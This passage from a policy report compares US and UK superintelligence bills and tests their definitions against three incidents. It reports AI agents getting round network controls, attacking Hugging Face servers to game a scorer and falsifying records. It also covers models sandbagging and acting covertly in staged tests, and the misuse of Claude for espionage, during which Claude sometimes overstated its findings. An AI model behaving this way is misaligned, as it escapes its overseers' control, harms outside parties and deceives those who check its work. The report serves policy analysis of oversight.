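| Future of Life Institute petition | Significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | None | The comparison |
| British private member's bill, September 2026 | None | Could seriously damage national security by subverting or sidelining the authorities | The danger |

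The petition's wording comes from CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, and the British wording from Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill requires a system to meet all three of its conditions, so its definition covers far fewer systems than Sanders and Casar's. Sanders and Casar would ban two kinds of system that wouldn't count as superintelligence under the 2025 bill. One is a model that reasons better than people in most fields but only answers questions and can't change itself. The other is a system that is poor at most things but good enough at hacking to bring down a government. The 2025 definition also only guides officials' planning, while Sanders and Casar's determines what is banned.

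The published descriptions don't specify which humans a system would be compared with. Suppose testers pick 100 tasks, and a model beats the average adult at 80 of them but the best specialist at only 30. The model would be illegal if the standard were the average adult, but not if it were the best specialist. Testers could also change the result by choosing different tasks. The petition avoids part of this problem by requiring a system to beat everyone, though a ban written that way would apply only very late in AI development.

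### Precursors

Casar also pointed to a ban on systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors' summary lists two other dangerous abilities, subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. Casar has added AI that develops new AI in place of humans.

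Accounts of the bill differ on what would happen to a model with one of these abilities. Casar spoke of a ban. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) cites the sponsors' section-by-section summary and describes self-modification as a warning sign. According to the press release, a new federal department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities.

Banning, monitoring and removing a capacity for deception are very different rules. Any competent chatbot can write a convincing lie or bluff at poker, so a literal ban on systems with "the capacity to deceive humans" would cover the whole industry. A requirement to monitor for deception is much easier to defend. A requirement to remove the ability falls somewhere between the two, but training a model not to use an ability often leaves it in place, and a tester may not be able to tell whether it is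 gone.

The British bill instead uses "precursors" to mean the resources and inputs that could go into building a superintelligence. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure an AI system's ability to deceive.

### The pause and the charter

The Act would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which according to Stan means any system trained with 10^25 operations or more. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and the FRONTIER Act. By the formula given earlier, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-4 had probably used twice that much compute by 2023. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for the AI Kill Switch Act, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so the pause would affect many start-ups as well as the largest companies.

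The pause would begin at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. A board of scientists would advise the department.

This would involve the government before training starts, which closes a gap that MIRI saw in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. But "fully staffed" is a strange condition for ending a pause, because government departments always have vacancies. A president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who favoured it could hire quickly and approve weak rules. CAISI's trouble keeping a director suggests that finding the staff would be hard.

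Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was hopeful about medical breakthroughs. A medical model trained with less compute could presumably go ahead, as long as it had none of the forbidden abilities.

### Deciding that a system has an ability it has not used

Individuals who broke or tried to get round the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution and loss of their charters.

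The 2023 order also covered a dangerous ability, evading human control through deception, but it only required the developer to answer questions. An official's mistake about a model would therefore have meant some extra paperwork for the company. Under this bill, a company might cease to exist because an official was wrong about whether its model could disempower humanity.

Somebody has to judge whether a system could disempower humanity before it does so, since nobody would be in a position to prosecute afterward. This is hard to judge for several reasons.

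Testers can't let a model try to overthrow a government. They have to test the skills it would need, such as hacking, persuasion, earning money and copying itself, and then guess whether it could combine them to succeed. The answer also depends on things outside the model. The same weights might be harmless on one isolated computer and dangerous in a million copies with internet access and human helpers. A scheming model could also deliberately do badly on the tests.

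Even a good test would produce many false alarms if the forbidden ability were rare. Suppose that one advanced model in 100 really could disempower humanity, and that a test detects 90 percent of those models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Among 1,000 models, the test would find nine of the ten dangerous ones and flag about 50 of the 990 harmless ones:

share of flagged models that are dangerous = 9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15 percent

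A 15 percent chance is ample reason to stop training and investigate, but it is far too low to justify sending anyone to prison, and one dangerous model would still have passed.

A developer may also learn that it has broken the Act only after doing so, because the Act bans *developing* a superintelligence and abilities appear during training. Courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and a defence lawyer would raise this. It would be fairer to punish a developer for defying a finding by the department than for failing to predict one.

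Lawmakers usually deal with this kind of problem by banning something easier to observe. To restrict unusually dangerous guns, Congress in 1994 listed particular models and features, such as folding stocks. Manufacturers then sold similar guns without the listed features. The 10^25 threshold would work in much the same way. Officials could check it without predicting what a model will do, but developers would look for ways to get the same abilities from less compute. The pause and the charter would probably have most of the practical effect, with the definition of superintelligence as a fallback.

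A backstop is needed early, though. The department would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", and a system that truly met the disempowerment test might be able to prevent its own destruction.

If a model copied itself to an outside server during a test, that would be good evidence of a dangerous ability, but it would not prove that the model was a superintelligence. If the company had trained the model above the threshold during the pause, it would already have broken the law, whether or not the model escaped.

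### The case for a ban

Supporters' best argument is that some mistakes can't be corrected. Fines, lawsuits and incident reports only work if people survive the accident and can learn from it. A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths, and many researchers put the chance higher. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has estimated 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, gave more than 10 percent within a decade. These are personal judgements that nobody has a method for checking, but they would have to be too high by a very large factor for the risk to be acceptable.

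Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and objected to taking that gamble. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and spoke for himself, expected the current path to end in an existential catastrophe. They know the technology well, but people who sign such statements are not a random sample of their colleagues.

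Sanders and Casar also argued that companies can't be trusted to stop by themselves. They cited the summer's escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they complained that Big Tech was losing control of its own technology and pointed out that AI companies had promised to halt if their models became too hard to operate safely. A ban would apply to every American developer at once, so none would lose customers to a less careful American rival.

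Casar said that letting companies set their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a slight overstatement, but drug makers must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. A similar rule for AI would ease the measurement problem, because the company would have to prove that its model lacked a forbidden ability. Putting the burden of proof on the company works for approvals but not for prison sentences, where the government has to prove its case.

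### The case against

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 reply to a call for an international ban, argues that fear of a machine takeover comes from science fiction and misreads the technology. It also argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. In its view, the same system that could design a virus might also design a universal vaccine, or help against asteroids, climate change and supply chain collapse, so banning it would give up those defences along with the threat.

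That objection is a strong argument against banning every system that exceeds humans in most domains, since such a system might be safe and very useful, but it is less convincing against banning one that could disempower humanity. Delaying a vaccine by ten years does terrible harm, but people can still develop it later, and they can't recover from extinction. The article also supports testing and approving at least the more powerful systems, which is close to what the new department would do after the pause.

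The administration also objects to a new department. Forkast reports that all G20 members endorsed principles in early September that advise against creating AI-specific regulators. Michael Kratsios, who co-hosted the talks, said policymakers should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem". The House task force gave similar advice in 2024. Both leave the same gap for unreleased general-purpose models.

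The most common objection concerns competition with China. President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and Casar acknowledged that some people in the tech industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The worry is reasonable, because CAISI's comparisons in 2026 put the best Chinese open model only about four to six months behind similar American ones. The United States could lose its lead during a year-long pause if Chinese developers kept going.

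The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. In a television interview posted as Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compared this to the Cold War. The US and the Soviet Union limited their weapons together, whereas this pause would start immediately, whether or not China agreed. Satellites could count missile silos, and they can spot a large data centre, but they can't show what is being trained there.

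The two sides mostly disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If nobody can, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and a lead over China is worth giving up. If developers can, a pause gives a rival a huge advantage. Sanders and Trump could each be right given their assumptions, and neither has good evidence about a system that doesn't exist yet.

Some groups worried about advanced AI also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

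### Khanna, El-Sayed and the next Congress

Two related proposals have appeared only in press reports. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a Human Control Over AI Act, and Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, has a policy framework. Neither has bill text to analyse, and El-Sayed can't introduce a bill until he takes his seat in January 2027.

The title of Khanna's bill could describe quite different laws. "Human control" could mean that a person must approve an AI's decisions, as Biden's national security framework required for some military uses, or that people must always be able to correct or shut down the system. Only the second requirement would address superintelligence directly. In September, Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", a more modest aim than a worldwide ban.

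Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill were still in committee after the November elections. They will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them, and the Los Angeles Times considered them unlikely to pass even before the elections. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but the party is divided. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, dismissed a moratorium in March because he thought China would move faster. The sponsors would also need many Republican votes to override a veto.

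After the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause, a federal regulator and a permanent ban. She and Sanders repeated the call for action on 22 November, after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI. Wang had asked the industry to change course but did not endorse the bill.

The elections provide little evidence that voters want a ban. Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres passed with restrictions, but voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services.

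## Three real cases tested against the definitions

The federal definitions differ more when applied to the same event than their wording suggests. This section applies them to three cases. In the first, AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. In the second, hackers used a model for spying. In the third, models deceived their testers but harmed nobody. None of the federal texts was in force in any of these cases, because President Trump had already revoked the 2023 order and Congress hasn't passed the bills.

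### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around the controls on internet access and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, with a smaller part from agents running Sol itself.

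Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and told the public on 21 July. It also informed European regulators, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

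METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

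The agents were mostly trying to cheat. Many had been given impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They also falsified parts of their own records. METR estimated that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but that it served the goal.

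These findings have some limits. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. But the two reports agree on the main events, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate them.

### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

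This was misuse, because the hackers misled Claude about what they were doing and it then did roughly what they wanted, though it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work or secrets that were already public. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, banned the accounts, and notified victims and the authorities. Most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic, so outsiders can't easily check the percentages.

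### Deception in staged tests

Apollo Research and OpenAI published the remaining case, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, in September 2025. They tested whether training could stop models from scheming. Scheming is hard to measure directly, so they counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one scenario, a model found a document suggesting that a high score in chemistry would prevent its release, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose.

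The researchers used 26 evaluations with more than 180 staged environments. They trained versions of two OpenAI models to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for the smaller o4-mini.

That is a large improvement, but it may overstate how honest the models became. They sometimes realised they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. The tests also gave the models unusual opportunities to misbehave, so 13 percent is not an estimate of how often o3 deceived customers.

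### The answers

The table assumes that each text was in force at the time, that each model was large enough to qualify, and that the Commerce Department had designated the model where a bill requires it. An asterisk marks an answer that draws on published legal analysis. Answers without one are this report's own readings of the texts.

| Definition | Hugging Face intrusion | Espionage campaign | Staged tests |
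|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order: evading human control through deception | Probably yes | No | Unclear |
| 2025 bill (S. 2938): adverse AI incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act: reportable activity | Yes | Yes | Yes for released models, probably no for the retrained versions |
| AI Kill Switch Act: covered incident | Probably no | Probably no | No |
| FRONTIER Act: catastrophic risk | Disputed* | Probably no | No |
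| FRONTIER Act: critical safety incident | Probably yes as loss of control, disputed as deception* | Probably no | Probably no |

The assumption about size matters because the FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI points out that public data aren't enough to tell whether OpenAI's research model passed that figure. If it didn't, the bill wouldn't cover the model behind most of the attack. LawAI recommends that California avoid this problem in its own law by requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models.

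S. 2938 covers all three cases for different reasons. OpenAI's agents went beyond their intended scope, which is a loss-of-control scenario. The espionage campaign involved a risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary, a term that includes China. It also counts as a loss of control under the bill, as other jailbreaks do. The staged tests produced scheming, and the bill has no exclusion for tests.

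The definition in the 2023 order is based on what a model can do, so the answers depend on the abilities each case reveals. Falsifying a transcript is a good example of "obfuscation". This seems true even though the agents tried to fool an automated scorer rather than a person, because OpenAI's staff use the scorer to oversee the models. In the espionage case, people did most of the deceiving, so it fits the order's separate example about powerful cyberattacks much better.

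The staged tests are harder to classify because the order requires "high levels of performance". The 13 percent rate measures how often a model acts covertly, but a model could lie constantly and still be bad at evading control if it were caught every time. The retraining might not change whether the model meets the definition, because the order also covers models that someone could easily modify to regain a dangerous ability.

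### Answers that turn on severity

The Hugging Face attack fits two of the FRONTIER Act's routes to catastrophe, since the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nobody has reported any injuries, and no published estimate of the damage comes close to $1 billion. The dispute is over whether the model posed a foreseeable and material *risk* of harm on that scale.

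The closest published analysis, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), covers the state laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Under part of that definition, an incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest condition to meet, because the intrusion was far from an event that would cause mass injury or enormous damage.

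That reading of the incident is reasonable but perhaps too generous to the model. A system that can break into one company's servers without being told to might do the same at a hospital. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said highly capable agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. A regulator could quote that statement as evidence that the risk was foreseeable, though it wouldn't establish that 50 people might die.

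The FRONTIER Act's financial threshold is easier to reach because the U.S. House text counts damage to "intangible property", which could include stolen code or trade secrets. European law also treats serious harm to property as a reportable incident, but LawAI explains that "property" there seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission has had to rely on non-binding guidance to cover serious cybersecurity breaches.

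The espionage campaign is less likely to meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Nobody has published an estimate of what the stolen information was worth, and a court might treat the 30 targets as 30 incidents rather than one. It is also doubtful that the campaign fits either of the two relevant routes in the definition. The hackers relied mostly on openly available tools, so Anthropic could argue that Claude's help was "publicly available". The hackers also approved the important steps themselves, which looks like meaningful human oversight.

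Most of these arguments don't arise under the AI Incident Reporting Act because it sets no numerical minimum, and the campaign is a clear example of the hacking abilities it covers. Anthropic would have had seven days to tell the Commerce Department. It published its account about two months after detecting the campaign, although it had contacted the authorities earlier.

### Answers that turn on testing

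Two House bills treat the staged tests in opposite ways, for reasons unrelated to severity. The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing clearly covers them. The AI Incident Reporting Act's narrower exclusion doesn't apply to a model in production deployment, and OpenAI had released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, five months before the study appeared. The deliberate wrong answers that o3 gave in a made-up scenario would therefore have been reportable under the AI Incident Reporting Act.

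The retrained versions were experimental, so OpenAI could probably have left their remaining covert actions out of a report. It would have to report the old behaviour but not the evidence on how well its remedy worked, which is a little odd, though it could volunteer that evidence. The study also found covert actions in other companies' models. The bill gives a developer seven days to report once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred, so Google or Anthropic might have had to file a report after reading the study.

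The same exclusion probably wouldn't have applied to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI designed the evaluation to test whether agents could hack their assigned targets, and Hugging Face, a company outside the test, wasn't one of them. Arnold and Llerena read similar wording in the state laws this way, though they called the point arguable. Sol had also been released publicly on 9 July, two days before the main attack. Even if the exclusion applied, it covers only the bill's paragraph on evading control, so OpenAI would still have had to report its models' dangerous hacking abilities.

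An earlier report might have been the most useful. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff investigated an alert and traced it to agents in the same kind of evaluation, which were using an improvised message board and reaching other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. If that discovery was enough to start the reporting period under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Act would have required a report by 4 July, a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

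It's hard to say whether a report would have prevented the attack. The leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet understand what the message board meant, and Commerce officials might not have either. But writing the report would have forced somebody at OpenAI to explain why agents that were supposed to be isolated were talking to each other.

The AI Kill Switch Act is the difficult case. The U.S. House text excludes red-teaming only if it takes place "in a controlled environment". Supporters of the bill could argue that the agents had left that environment, so their attack no longer counted as red-teaming. OpenAI could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which has no such condition, and that the agents were still working on a structured test.

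The supporters' view makes more sense, since breaking into a stranger's servers isn't part of any test. But the bill also applies only to companies that make "such technology" available to others, and OpenAI had never offered the research model to anyone. Given both problems, the bill probably doesn't cover this case. The sponsors could fix much of this by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside a controlled environment, and by covering unreleased models.

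### Answers that turn on "loss of control"

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's disclosure rules. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the attack because it lacks California's injury requirement, but this is uncertain because the bill does not define "loss of control".

OpenAI could argue that it kept control. It stopped the active evaluations soon after investigating the alert of 19 July, and shut down the research model entirely over the following days. The incident might not count as a loss of control under a strict definition, such as one requiring that the operator can no longer prevent or reverse the results.

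Events two weeks earlier weaken that argument. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI's engineers took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes. By 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. A company doesn't have reliable control if a problem it fixes returns within days, even if it can eventually shut the agents down.

The bill's separate item on deception is less certain to apply. Arnold and Llerena noted in July that public reporting didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's findings a month later largely resolved that question, making the item easier to satisfy than Arnold and Llerena thought. But the catastrophic risk condition still applies, and a developer could reasonably say it wasn't met.

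The espionage campaign and the staged tests would qualify only if a court read "loss of control" about as broadly as S. 2938 defines it. The FRONTIER Act's structure counts against that reading. If every deception were already a loss of control, the Act's conditions on reports of deception would have no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law pointless.

Under a narrower reading, the FRONTIER Act would probably not require Anthropic to report a foreign government's use of Claude to attack 30 organisations. Nobody stole the model's weights, the known harm fell short of a catastrophe, Claude wasn't scheming against Anthropic, and Anthropic could ban the accounts. Anthropic might mention the campaign in other filings, but would not have to report it within 72 hours.

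The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control but is similarly unclear about who must be in control. A system qualifies if it pursues a goal not "intended by the developer or operator". The hackers intended the spying, but Anthropic didn't. If the hackers count as operators and either party's intention is enough, there was no loss of control. If both must intend the goal, every successful jailbreak could qualify as loss of control, and Homeland Security could order a shutdown over it. The first reading seems more natural for a bill about systems that resist their users, but the bill should have specified which one applies.

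The control-incident definition that NIST and the security agencies published in October 2026 handles these cases better because it excludes actions that an adversary directed. It covers the Hugging Face attack but not the espionage, which can then have its own category.

LawAI prefers to rely less on the phrase. Its proposed changes to California's law would make developers report observable events, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or carrying out an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not anyone is harmed. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify. Lawyers might still disagree about whether the espionage campaign was "autonomous", because a person approved four to six of its steps.
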